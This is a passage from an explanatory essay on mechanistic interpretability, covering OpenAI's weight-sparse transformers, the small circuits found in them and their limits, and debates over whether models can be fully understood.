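A commenter on the post objected that nobody can plan the most important discoveries around their uses, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would change. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but argues that too many already do, and that those researchers should check their insights by predicting the result of an experiment. That check suits the research on arithmetic, because someone who claims to know a model's heuristics should be able to predict which sums it will get wrong.

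### Better units, or cleaner models

Others suspect that models look messy because researchers have divided them up badly. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from the University of Oxford, notes that neurons and sparse autoencoder features are not always interpretable. It proposes either rethinking the units used to describe a model's computation, or questioning and editing models in ordinary language. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists as one problem that current methods for splitting networks into parts have weak foundations.

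The choice of units affects how complicated a mechanism looks. Arora and colleagues found much smaller circuits when they changed units, and neurons in Llama that look like separate rules can be parts of one circular representation. But no choice of units will shorten the description of an arbitrary list of facts.

OpenAI has tried to train models that are easier to divide up. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. They wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task with the rest of the model fixed at its average activations. The circuits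 were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss on its training data. The circuit that chooses between a single and a double quotation mark to end a string had 12 nodes and 9 edges.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far, and chooses two closing brackets if the average is high enough. If the detector outputs 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, a flat list with one opening bracket in 20 tokens and a nested list with two in 40 tokens both average 0.05, so the circuit cannot tell them apart. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the whole model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. They also made it close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before the list.

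Labels for arithmetic neurons have not yet produced this kind of prediction. The bracket circuit also shows that a clean circuit need not be a correct algorithm. It is small enough to draw, but it is a heuristic that gives the right answer only when the context is fairly short and contains no stray brackets.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed size, making a model sparser simplifies its circuits but worsens its predictions. Making the model larger improves this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect to train the most capable models this way.

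They have therefore begun to train sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. In one test, they changed a sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a string, then used the maps to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. The link to an ordinary model matters because a sparse model may solve a task differently, just as fixed attention led Zhong and colleagues' networks to learn the Pizza algorithm instead of the Clock.

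The paper's three hand-analysed circuits were also ones that looked simple. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) examines whether individual weights make sense over all the training data. This is a harder question because a component can do different jobs on different inputs. OpenAI acknowledges in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) that large parts of its sparse models remain unexplained and that the approach may not extend to more capable systems. Gao and colleagues add that such systems may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

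Leo Gao, the paper's first author, still defends the original goal of understanding networks completely. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), he argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really going on, and he cites the sparse circuits as progress. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, published two weeks later, credits the pragmatists with grounding their work in real behaviour but argues that both camps are missing something.

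A commenter on Gao's essay replied that no person could hold a full understanding of an advanced model, because the world is very detailed and models absorb much of that detail. The commenter also considered the weaker goal of being able to answer any particular question about the model, given enough time. A table of facts or a long list of heuristics would be much less of an obstacle to that goal, if researchers could find the entries relevant to a question and show that they had missed none.
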